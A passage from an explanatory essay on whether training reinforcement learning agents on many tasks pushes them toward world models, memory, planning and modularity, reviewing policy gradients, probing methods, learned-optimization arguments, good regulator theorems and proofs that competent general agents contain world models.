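# Does training on many tasks push reinforcement learning agents toward rich internal structure?

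## What "many tasks" and "internal structure" mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, such as a game or a simulated workshop, and receives a number called the reward. It then adjusts itself so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models.

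Reward depends only on results, so two agents can get the same reward and still work quite differently inside. One might plan routes using something like a map of its surroundings, while another follows a long list of rules, each for one situation. Training on a single fixed task often doesn't favour the map over the list. Researchers disagree about whether having to succeed at many tasks favours the map, partly because "many tasks" can mean several different things, and so can the claim that an agent "has" a map.

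### How an agent learns from reward

An agent might, for example, be placed in a small maze with two rooms, a door between them and a lamp somewhere inside. It can turn left, turn right or step forward. Its only reward is 1 for reaching the lamp, which ends the episode (one run from start to finish). The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed, and any goal it receives, to its next action. The policy is usually a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ.

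Suppose the agent comes to a fork. Its observation is an image of the fork, and its untrained policy gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each. It turns right, and a few moves later it reaches the lamp and receives its reward of 1. Now the policy changes. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general form of the update for a large family of methods, the policy gradient methods:

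∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

Here J(θ) is the agent's expected reward, and ∇J(θ) is the direction to nudge the parameters to increase it. π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ, and E is an average over episodes. The weight Ψₜ measures how well things went after step t; in the simplest version, it is the total reward that followed. So the update makes each action more probable in proportion to the reward that came after it. If the policy consists of one adjustable score per direction and the nudge has a size of 0.2, this single success raises the probability of turning right from 0.50 to about 0.55. Training repeats this update many times.

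Most methods also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. In Murphy's example, γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which favours the quicker route.

The formula contains no term for memory, foresight or a sensible division of labour. This kind of training, in which no component explicitly learns to predict the environment, is called model-free. It is the interesting case for the dispute because if such an agent has a predictive model, it developed one without being explicitly trained to.

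The standard mathematical description of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, R is the reward function, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and p is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In the maze, a state consists of the agent's position and direction, whether the door is open, and where the lamp is.

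An agent often can't observe the full state. A partially observable MDP adds a set of observations O and a function φ that maps the true state to what the agent observes. Murphy's example is an image of a door, which could match many places in a building, each requiring a different action. A policy based only on the current image can't distinguish these places. To do better, it needs the history hₜ of past observations and actions, which makes it π(aₜ | hₜ). In practice, designers give the policy the last few frames or use a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the history from step to step.

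### What can vary from task to task

Kirk and colleagues model a collection of tasks as a *contextual* MDP. Each episode has a context c that stays fixed until the episode ends and can alter everything about the MDP except the available actions. The task distribution, p(c), determines which tasks the agent trains on and how often each comes up. The agent's objective is to maximize its average reward over tasks drawn from p(c). In Procgen, a suite of simple video games, the context is a random seed that generates a level. The usual protocol trains the agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full range.

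Tasks can differ in their goal. The maze stays the same, but sometimes the agent must reach the lamp and sometimes a key, so R changes. The agent normally receives a description of the goal g as part of its input, which makes it a goal-conditioned agent with a policy π(a | s, g).

The rules of the world can change too. If the floor becomes slippery or the door needs two pushes, T changes. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) studies cases where physical properties such as gravity and friction vary between contexts while the reward function stays fixed. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes the task from the environment in notation, using g for the task and e for the environment.

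In other cases, only the layout and appearance change. The rooms have different shapes or the walls are a different color, which changes the starting state and the function φ. Real projects often combine several kinds of variation. *Explore-Go* (2024) notes that the dynamics, the camera images or both may change when engineers move a robot policy from simulation to hardware.

There is good reason to expect these kinds of variation to affect the agent differently. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, point out that covering a game's surfaces with random textures doesn't change the best action. One fixed policy can be optimal on every such task, and training rewards the agent for ignoring the textures. Learning to ignore them is useful, but it gives the agent no evident reason to remember or predict anything.

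Hidden changes to physics can create a need for memory. In many standard simulated-robot tasks, the agent observes only the positions and velocities of the joints, and a single observation does not reveal the strength of gravity. Irpan and Song argue that, because low and high gravity call for different actions, no policy that sees only the present observation can be optimal under both. To act optimally, the agent must use its history, unless the designers add gravity to the observation. A memoryless policy can still do tolerably on average by compromising between the worlds, so the pressure towards memory depends on how much reward that compromise gives up. The same reasoning applies to layout, since an agent that sees the whole maze from above has less need for memory than one that must find the walls by walking into them.

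When the goal varies and the agent receives it as input, no information need be hidden from the agent, but the right action at a given spot in the maze now depends on the goal. An agent with three goals can memorise three routes, but when there are thousands of goals built out of one another, a single fact (pushing the door opens it) helps with many of them, and storing that fact once may be better than storing every route. This advantage that training gives to solutions that work across tasks is called generalisation pressure. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) offers one formal proof of how far this pressure forces an agent to learn a model of its environment, and adds that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a state has two parts, X and Y, and X drives Y. The transition probabilities are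 enough to plan for any goal, but they almost always fit equally well with Y driving X. An agent that must cope with changes to the environment needs to know which part drives the other.

Most test suites mix several kinds of variation. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, and 34 vary more than one of these. Nearly all the suites that vary a single factor change only appearance or layout. Ten vary only the observations, nine only the starting state, one only the dynamics and none only the reward. An experimenter who adds tasks from a mixed suite and finds a change inside the network has to work out which kind of variation caused it.

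### The kinds of structure in dispute

Six things come up repeatedly in arguments about what trained agents contain. The signs in the table all refer to the two-room maze.

| Structure | What it is | An observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the present state | Information about how things stand now | The network's activity tracks which room the agent is in, whatever the colour of the walls |
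| Memory | Information carried over from earlier observations | At the same fork, with the same view, the agent turns towards wherever it saw the lamp earlier |
| World model | Information sufficient to predict how the environment will change after each action | An observer can work out, from the agent's activity or its choices, what pushing the door would do |
| Planning | Choosing an action by representing and evaluating its future consequences before acting | The network encodes a route before the first step, and altering that encoding alters the step |
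| Modularity | Organisation into parts that each do a distinct job, so that changing or removing one has little effect on the others | Removing one group of units stops the agent opening doors and leaves its walking intact |
| Represented goals | An internal encoding of the outcome towards which the agent steers | Overwriting the encoding sends the agent, by a sensible route, to a different place |

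An agent can have some of these without the rest. For example, it can know which room it is in without knowing where the door leads. Richens and colleagues reserve "world model" for an approximation of the transition function T, which excludes representations of the current state alone. Zhu uses the term for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A network that only tracks the agent's position would meet Zhu's definition but not the narrower one. The narrower definition is the relevant one for planning, which requires predictions.

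An agent that follows special-case rules can also show most of the signs. If an agent takes the other door when the first is locked, it may be evaluating routes, or it may have learned a rule for that door after often finding it locked in training. The same behaviour in a maze unlike any in training is better evidence that the agent is evaluating routes.

### Recoverable, present, used, organised

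Suppose the door in the maze sticks and opens on seven tries out of ten. Saying that the agent "has" this fact could mean any of four things.

An outsider might be able to infer the door's chance of success from the agent's behaviour by offering it a choice between the door and a detour with a known chance of success. If a nearly optimal agent prefers the door when the detour works 60 per cent of the time, and the detour when it works 80 per cent of the time, then the door's chance lies roughly between those figures. This doesn't require looking inside the network, where no particular pattern of activity need correspond to that probability. The proof by Richens and colleagues relies on either-or choices like this, and they state that it establishes that the policy encodes a world model but doesn't show that the agent uses one to plan.

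The fact might instead be present in the network's activity while the agent acts. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier that learns to read some quantity from that activity. To test for memory, an experimenter could let the agent walk past the door until the door is out of sight, then record the activity as a list of numbers h, along with whether the door was open. After several thousand episodes, the experimenter trains a linear probe, which computes a score w·h + b and learns the w and b that best separate "open" from "shut". If the probe does well on episodes it has not seen, the activity contains the information. If it does badly, either the information is absent or the probe is too simple to find it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the workings of trained networks, notes.

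Probe results are easy to over-interpret. The survey warns that a network can hold information left over from earlier processing that its later computation never uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, relays a different concern, that a complex probe may infer features the network itself does not use. Richens and colleagues similarly object that with a supervised probe, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together. Training the same probe on the raw observations provides a helpful comparison, because if the door is in plain view, reading its state from the network's activity shows very little.

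To show that the agent uses the information to choose its actions, an experimenter has to intervene, which means altering the network's internal activity and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. In the maze, the experimenter would shift h along the direction w until the probe reads "shut", while leaving the door open and the camera image unchanged. If the agent now takes the detour, the encoding was guiding it. The prediction needs to be specific because scrambling a network's activity will usually disturb its behaviour somehow. If the agent just started spinning in circles, for example, that would not show that it uses the information about the door.

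Finally, the information or skill might sit in a separate part of the network. Researchers usually test for this with ablation, which means removing a component, for example by setting the output of a group of units to zero. If the agent can then no longer open doors but still walks to any lamp it can see, that suggests the component is specialised for opening doors. If the agent loses every ability, the component was necessary but not specialised. If nothing changes, the agent may not use the component, or other units may duplicate its work.

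Evidence of one kind of structure is not necessarily evidence of the others. For example, an agent could use its knowledge of the door in every decision even if that knowledge were spread across the whole network, with no part that anyone could remove cleanly.

### Reward as a training signal

The question people often ask, whether agents develop anything "beyond simple reward maximisation", confuses what the training process does with what the trained agent does. In the worked example, the reward was used only to update the policy. After training, one could disconnect the reward and the agent would still walk to the lamp. Some designs do give the policy past rewards as input. Kirk and colleagues include them in the history that a policy may use, whereas Zhu's history contains only observations and actions. Even an agent that receives past rewards may treat them as clues about its situation,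 without aiming to get more.

The "reward hypothesis" proposes that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. Murphy comments that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Even if the hypothesis is true, it is about how goals can be expressed and doesn't determine what a particular network computes. Rich internal structure is also compatible with maximising reward, because memory and a world model may help an agent get more reward, and training would then favour them.

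Whether a trained agent represents reward, the lamp, or something else that coincided with both is a separate empirical question. If the lamp stood in the north-east corner in every training episode, heading for the lamp and heading for that corner earned identical reward. The training record therefore can't show which one the agent was heading for, and an experimenter has to move the lamp to find out.

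## Three answers and the reasons for them

Researchers tend to give one of three answers when they ask whether training on many tasks gives an agent something like a map. Some think it forces the agent to develop general mechanisms, because there are soon too many tasks to learn a separate solution for each. Others reply that simple rules for reacting to the immediate surroundings can be enough for a wide range of tasks. Still others think the number of tasks matters less than how the tasks differ and what limits the agent has.

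### Breadth forces structure

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when a trained network will be an "optimizer", a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A network that predicts where several routes lead and takes the best one would qualify.

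They compare two ways of finding a good policy. Training can tune the network in advance, or the network can search for a policy once it sees the situation. They measure the work this takes in bits, one for each halving of the set of candidate policies. Tuning in advance has to cover every situation the agent might meet, whereas a search only has to cover the current one.

They turn this into a small model. Suppose there are N situations, each requiring a completely different policy, and training has P bits of work to spend. Building a network that can do x bits of searching costs f(x), and training spreads what is left over the N situations. Each situation then benefits from

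(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits of work, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest. Hubinger and colleagues leave f open, but some invented numbers show the effect. Let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With two situations, the best x is 1, and tuning in advance supplies nearly all of the 5,000 or so bits that each situation gets. With 100 situations the best x is 50, and search supplies 50 bits out of 125. With 200, it pays to spend the entire budget on search, which gives each situation 100 bits where tuning alone would give 50.

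Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. I think most of the result depends on the assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy. If one simple rule works in all N situations, training effort doesn't have to be split N ways, and search loses its advantage.

They also argue from compression. Training tends to favour simple policies, and a general method for finding paths takes less space to write down than a list of every turn in a long maze. So a strong enough preference for short descriptions could produce a network that solves any maze, even if it trained on only one. But they expect a preference for fast computation to favour rules of thumb worked out in advance. They concede that simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly. They also concede that many machine learning systems of the time were probably better off as collections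 of well-tuned rules of thumb, because they used far more computation in training than in operation. The paper reports no experiments on any of this.

Matt Botvinick, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, made a related claim in a 2020 interview. His group had used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks on series of related tasks, and the networks developed learning algorithms of their own. Botvinick said this is unavoidable once a system has memory and reward shapes how it uses that memory across related tasks. Suppose each episode offers two levers, and the better lever changes from episode to episode. A fixed preference does badly, but a network that remembers its choices and rewards can try both levers and stay with the better one. Training will reinforce that habit, and engineers can then freeze the network's parameters and it will still learn which lever is better. "Unavoidable"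 seems too strong as a general claim, because if a light shows which lever is better, the network only has to learn to follow the light.

The researcher John Wentworth wants to replace arguments like these with proofs. His *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposes a research programme on what kinds of agent a selection process, such as machine learning, natural selection or competition for profit, will favour across a broad class of environments. He wants the theorems to establish what parts an agent has, what passes between them, and how they relate to the underlying physical or computational system. His standard example of an existing result is the family of coherence theorems, which show that any strategy not dominated by another is equivalent to maximising expected utility. The equivalence is only in behaviour, which is one reason Wentworth considers these theorems inadequate.

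Wentworth described the results he hoped for in a follow-up post, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (johnswentworth, 2021). He expects the most useful ones to be about solutions that are "broad" and "robust". A solution is broad if small changes to its parameters barely reduce its performance, and a step-by-step search is unlikely to find a solution that isn't broad. It is robust if small changes to the environment barely reduce its performance. Training uses only a finite sample of situations, and Wentworth argues that the noise in that sample favours robust solutions. He also endorses the argument of Hubinger and colleagues, which he restates in terms of timing. If the best choice varies a lot, and the agent will have the information to predict it when the time comes, he thinks it makes sense to leave the choice until then. He believed that agents evolved on a large scale in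 complex enough environments would have separate parts for modelling, goals and search, but he presented this as a conjecture. Richens and colleagues have since proved one result of the kind he wanted, about world models.

### Reactive rules are enough

Herbert Simon (1969), in *The Psychology of Thinking*, describes an ant making its way home across a beach. Its path bends around pebbles and crosses steep dunes at an angle. Someone who saw only a sketch of the path might take it for the track of a skier or a sailing boat, or even a student's search for a proof. Simon argues that the path's complexity comes from the beach. The ant has a rough sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle as it comes. He suggests that a machine with a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around whatever it can't cross, would behave much as the ant does.

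Complex behaviour in a trained agent does not necessarily mean that the agent has complex internal machinery. An agent that takes a different route through each of a thousand levels may have a separate plan for each one, or it may follow a single rule that produces different routes because the walls are arranged differently.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, turned a similar idea into an engineering method in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). He built mobile robots out of layers, each of which connected sensors to motors fairly directly. The lowest layer avoided collisions, the next made the robot wander, and another sent it towards distant places. The robots had no central map. Brooks argued that explicit models get in the way of this kind of simple intelligence. He thought a robot does better to use the world as its own model, because it can look again whenever it needs to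 know something, and what it sees is never out of date.

Brooks's robots show that reactive control is enough for some real tasks in cluttered rooms. They can't show what training would find, because Brooks designed the layers himself. Reactive control also fails when the robot needs to know something it can't sense at the time, such as what is behind a door or what will happen several moves later. Simon describes the same limitation in his ant, which can't foresee the obstacles between it and home and, he says, is easy to trap in deep detours.

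Simon also supports this view less clearly than people sometimes suggest. He proposes that human beings, viewed as behaving systems, are quite simple too, but he reaches that conclusion partly by counting a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. By that definition, a network could contain a detailed map and still be "simple" if the machinery that uses the map was simple, but anyone asking whether training produces a map would count the map as part of the agent.

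### It depends on what the tasks test

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a 1970 paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. Taken literally, the claim implies that competence at even one task guarantees a model. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof shows much less. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, and it counts the regulator as a model if its output depends only on that state, so a device that copies its input to its output would qualify.

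His repaired version is more useful here, because it identifies what the tasks have to be like. The agent first receives some information about the world and decides what to keep in memory. Later it receives more information, which can determine what "game" it is playing, and only then does it act. Wentworth proves that the agent's memory must amount to a full set of probabilities for the state of the world, given what it first saw, if four conditions hold:

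- The agent makes optimal decisions.
- The information arrives in stages, so the agent has to carry some of it forward.
- The agent stores as little as it can without losing optimality.
- Whenever two early observations call for different probabilities, at least one later game has a different best choice under each.

The variety of tasks matters for the last condition. Suppose an agent glimpses the sticky door from the two-room maze and, depending on what it sees, should conclude that the door has either a 60 or a 90 per cent chance of opening. Later, it must choose between the door and a detour. If the detour always works half the time, the door is the better choice in both cases, and an agent with a minimal memory would discard the difference. Adding one task in which the detour works 80 per cent of the time would require the agent to remember which glimpse it had, but adding a thousand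 more in which it works half the time would not.

This argument supports the view that agents acquire only the distinctions their tasks test. Breadth matters because a broader collection of tasks will usually test more distinctions, but the number of tasks is a poor guide to how many. The proof's other conditions matter too. An agent with plenty of spare memory has no need to discard anything, so it could keep its raw observations and work out the probabilities later or not at all. Real training also doesn't reach exact optimality, and the proof doesn't cover agents that only come close.

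### A grid with a hundred goals

For example, an agent might move one cell at a time on an open 10 by 10 grid, where any cell can be the goal and the agent knows its own position and the goal's. The most literal policy is a lookup table with an entry for each combination of position and goal, or 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. If each task instead names two different goals to visit in order, there are 100 × 100 × 99 = 990,000 combinations. The table needs about twice that many entries if the agent's moves must also depend on whether it has already reached the first goal.

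A large network could probably store a table of this size. Learning the table is harder, because the agent has to try every entry, probably many times, and experience with one entry doesn't help it with the others. An agent that learns a rule covering many entries improves on all of them at once. The pressure to generalise can therefore start well before the network runs out of room.

In the open grid, the rule is to compare the agent's column with the goal's and move sideways until they match, then do the same for the row. These two comparisons replace all 10,000 entries, always give a shortest route, and would work just as well in a grid of a million cells. The rule uses no memory or prediction, so going from one goal to a hundred has produced a compact solution with hardly any structure. For two goals in order, the agent also needs one bit of memory to record whether it has reached the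 first, and it can then apply the same comparisons to whichever goal comes next.

Now suppose a wall runs along the sixth column, with a gap only in the top row. An agent at column 5, row 5, whose goal is at column 7, row 5, will push against the wall forever. The shortest route takes 12 moves, and the first five take the agent further from the goal. Simon's ant gets caught in this kind of trap. A single patch fixes the problem by sending the agent to the top row first whenever the goal is not on its side of the wall. The patched policy contains one fact about the layout but has no general ability to find routes.

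The patches stop being practical if the walls move in every episode. Each cell could be wall or floor, which allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ layouts, or about 10³⁰. If the agent can see the whole layout, a short procedure works for any solvable one. It labels the goal 0, the floor cells next to it 1, the unlabelled floor cells next to those 2, and so on until the labels reach the agent. The agent then always steps to a lower number. This compact solution is a planner, because it uses knowledge of which moves are possible to work out where they lead before the agent takes one.

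Even so, a reactive agent can sometimes reach the goal without planning. In a maze of narrow corridors whose walls all connect, an agent that keeps to the left-hand wall will eventually pass through every cell, though it will usually take longer than a planner. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.89 if the agent reaches the goal after 12 steps, and about 0.37 after 100. How strongly training favours the planner depends partly on that difference, and also on whether training can find the planner at all. Hubinger and colleagues note that training proceeds by small improvements, so it may miss an excellent algorithm if partial versions of it perform badly.

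The pressure to compress favours compact solutions, which have rich internal structure only when the tasks require it. I think this is the most defensible of the three positions, and it keeps what is right in the other two. But it is also the least informative until someone specifies which tasks require what structure.

### Where the real disagreements are

Part of the dispute is about whether competence implies knowledge, and the answer depends largely on how little can count as knowledge. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that whenever an agent keeps itself or its environment within some desired set of states, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about the environment that it updates in response to sensory input. The theorem needs very few assumptions, but the beliefs may be trivial. An agent with only one internal state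 can succeed in a forgiving environment, and the observer would then have to attribute to it a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues also stress that the observer imposes the model from outside, and that another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same agent. A theorem about behaviour can leave the internal structure entirely open, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) acknowledges that its own result does so.

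An agent may have substantial knowledge without using it to plan. In the open grid, when the goal is the next cell to the right, the agent's choice shows which action leads there. An observer who tried every neighbouring goal could therefore work out the effects of all the useful moves and recover a model of the grid from the policy, even though the agent only ever compares two pairs of numbers.

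It is also unclear whether breadth is the cause. Hubinger and colleagues list several other factors that could encourage learned search, including the size of the network, its ability to store intermediate results and the strength of the preference for simple solutions. In their single-maze example, training would produce a general maze-solver without any variety of tasks. An experimenter who adds tasks and also enlarges the network can't tell which change was responsible. The diversity hypothesis, which ties readable features inside a network to varied training data, has the same problem.

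The resulting machinery need not come in separate parts. The agent with two goals needs a way to move to a cell and a record of which goal is next, but a network could behave identically whether it kept these apart or mixed them across all its units. johnswentworth expects separation, partly because a change inside one part would then leave the others working. He cites simulations in which goals that vary in a modular way produced modular systems, though he knew of no general theorem.

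Finally, people disagree about what such an agent pursues. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between the objective an observer could infer from a system's behaviour and an objective the system uses to choose its actions. Even a bottle cap has an objective of the first kind, which is to behave like a bottle cap. An agent that searches needs a way to rank its options, and training on reward doesn't determine whether it will rank them by the reward, by one stable goal or by a collection of goals.

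## Does success at many goals require a model of the environment?

Rodney Brooks thought a robot could do without an internal map by sensing the world directly. Richens and colleagues treat this as a mathematical question and prove that, in one class of environments, an agent can't succeed at a wide range of goals without learning how its environment works. An observer can estimate the probability of every outcome of every action from such an agent's choices, with an error that shrinks as the agent gets better.

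### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities are fixed, and the agent sees the whole state. It is also "communicating", meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. This rules out irreversible changes, such as permanently breaking a lamp in a maze.

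The simplest goal is to reach some state, perhaps together with a particular action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also consist of alternatives joined by "or". Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a series of steps that must each succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault.

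The agent chooses each action deterministically, based on the goal and its history so far. It counts as competent if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any policy could achieve. With δ = 0.1, if the best policy achieves a goal 60 per cent of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 54 per cent of the time. Under this definition, the agent can have any training or architecture, and its preferences need not be consistent.

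### A bet on a sticky door

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. For example, an experimenter who doesn't know that the door opens on seven pushes out of ten might give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: turn left now and then have the door open at most six times in ten pushes, or turn right now and then have it open more than six times in ten.

After the first turn, the agent has no influence on the count. It has to keep returning to the closed door and pushing until it has made ten attempts. Because the environment is communicating and the goal has no deadline, a good agent can always do this. The number of openings is then a matter of luck. So the first turn is a bet, and the better side depends only on the door's chance of opening. The experimenter repeats the question with other thresholds k in place of six:

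| Threshold k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The best agent switches from right to left at k = 7, the median number of openings. The probability that the door opens is estimated as (k − ½) divided by the number of attempts, which is 0.65 here. More attempts would bring the estimate closer to the true value of 0.7. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

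An imperfect agent can move the switch only slightly. At k = 6, an agent with δ = 0.1 needs a success rate of at least 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.58, so it can't choose the side that wins 35 per cent of the time. Even an agent with δ = 0.5 could move the switch only to six or eight, because at five and at eight the better side wins so much more often that the agent has to choose it.

### How accurate the model has to be

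For goals of depth n greater than 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.24 at n = 11 and 0.075 at n = 101. A bet with m attempts has depth 2m + 1, so these depths correspond to 5 attempts and 50.

The recovered model can be accurate even when the agent fails often, provided the goals are deep enough. An agent with δ = 0.9 need only succeed a tenth as often as the best policy. With goals of depth n = 101, its recovered model could be off by up to 0.22, but at n = 10,001 the limit falls to about 0.022. An agent that is even slightly competent at very long goals must therefore have accurate information about its environment. When δ is small, the error shrinks faster, roughly as the sum of a term in δ/√n and a term in 1/n.

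For rare events, the limit on error can be larger than the probability being estimated. For an outcome with P = 0.001, the limit at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, five times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the standard without having learned that pushing the door occasionally makes the ceiling collapse.

The bound gives no information at n = 1, so Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can act optimally without its choices revealing any probability. The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Every policy is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of P from 0 to 1. In less contrived environments, a short-sighted agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state. But it can know that pushing a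 door is more likely to open it than kicking it without knowing whether pushing works 70 per cent of the time or 2 per cent.

With 20 states, there are about a million sets of states that an agent might have to reach on its next step. An agent could be perfect at all of these goals without its policy determining a model, whereas about 50 well-chosen bets, each with 50 attempts, are enough to estimate a transition's probability quite closely. In this theorem, whether the policy determines a model depends mainly on the length and content of the goals. The number of goals matters only because the bets have to cover different thresholds and transitions.

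### Extracting a model from twenty states

Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. The agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents at each length. The researchers then used a simplified set of bets on whether a transition would happen a given number of times in a row or fail a given number of times in a row.

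With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. More experienced agents could also handle deeper goals. Richens and colleagues measured the greatest depth at which each agent's average shortfall stayed within 4 per cent. The error fell roughly in proportion to that depth to the power −1/2, which matches the rate in the theorem.

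Every agent failed completely at some goals. Even one complete failure sets δ to 1, and the theorem then guarantees nothing, yet the extraction still worked. This is encouraging because any real agent will probably fail completely at some goals.

However, these agents had models by design. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its exploration, then planned with those estimates. The extraction procedure used only the agent's choices, but those choices were already based on a model. Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 reduced the best average error only from 0.034 to 0.031, and the remaining error probably came from the agents' own estimates. With 10,000 steps and 100 pairs of state and action, an agent sees each pair about 100 times, and a probability of 0.2 estimated from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03. The experiment is good evidence that the extraction works, but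 it can't show that model-free training produces agents competent enough for the theorem to apply.

### A regulator that does nothing

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem is a similar-sounding but much weaker result, because it counts any fixed response to the system's state as a model. Richens and colleagues point out that even a constant response qualifies. For example, if a room stays at 20 degrees unaided, a heater that is always off regulates it perfectly. The heater then counts as a model of the room, even though nobody could use it to predict what would happen if someone opened a window.

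A related problem with the coherence theorems that Wentworth finds inadequate is that the beliefs they attribute to an agent needn't be true. Richens and colleagues observe that one could attribute some beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts completely at random. Their own theorem recovers the environment's actual probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in that environment, rather than that the agent is consistent.

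### Random choices, hidden states and average scores

The original theorem covers only deterministic agents that observe their whole environment and are competent at every goal. Trained agents usually meet none of these conditions, and in 2026 several researchers tried to relax them.

Many reinforcement learning methods produce policies that choose at random among actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that agents with such policies must still learn their environment if δ is below ½. The limit is needed because an agent that decides every bet by tossing a fair coin wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best policy, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment. Below the limit, the error in the recovered model still shrinks as the bets get longer, but the guarantee is looser than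 for a deterministic agent. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, the bound on the error is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for a deterministic agent.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals that the agent must be good at. His bets have only two branches, such as "the door opens three times in a row" or "the door fails on the next push". If the door opens with probability 0.7, three openings in a row have a probability of 0.343 and one failure has a probability of 0.3, so an optimal agent bets on the openings. If the bet requires four openings, the agent bets on the failure, because 0.7⁴ is about 0.24. These two choices imply that the door opens with a probability between 0.68 and 0.72. With longer streaks, the error falls in proportion to log n / n.

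Strangely, the same bounds hold in his extension to partly hidden environments, even if every state looks identical to the agent. An agent that can never tell where it is must apparently still know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so the agent can fulfil its side of the bet by wandering at random until it has pushed the door often enough. It may never know that it has succeeded, and it uses its knowledge only to make the opening bet.

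So the result depends on the goals referring to more than what the agent observes. If they referred only to its observations, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about that world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make his theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be a good strategy.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxes the demand for competence at every goal. Training rewards an agent for its average performance, so he assumes only that its regret is small on average over the whole collection of bets. His Theorem 1 starts from a simple identity. Suppose the better side of a bet wins with probability ½ + d. Then

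regret = (probability of taking the worse side) × 4d / (1 + 2d)

If the better side wins 90 per cent of the time, a regret of 0.1 means that the agent takes the worse side only about 11 per cent of the time. If it wins 55 per cent of the time, the same regret allows the agent to take the worse side more often than not. Clear-cut bets therefore reveal what an agent knows, and close ones reveal little. Choosing a cut-off γ between close and clear bets, Nayebi shows that the average error over all transitions is at most

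t/√m + δ̄/c, plus a term of order 1/m

where m is the number of attempts in a bet, δ̄ is the average regret, c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). Since c is always below 1, an average regret of 0.1 leaves this limit above 0.1 however long the bets become. Under the original theorem, any δ below 1 was good enough if the goals were long enough. An average allows an agent to be wrong about some doors altogether, as long as it is right about most of the others, and longer bets don't change that.

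Nayebi also has to rule out a version of the useless heater. If the same side wins nearly every bet in the collection, an agent that always takes that side has low average regret without having learned anything about any particular case. His results for partly hidden environments, which he uses to draw conclusions about memory and modularity, therefore require a fair share of clear-cut bets in each direction. Training an agent on thousands of mazes provides very little variety in this respect if each has a door that almost always opens.

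### Competence in patches

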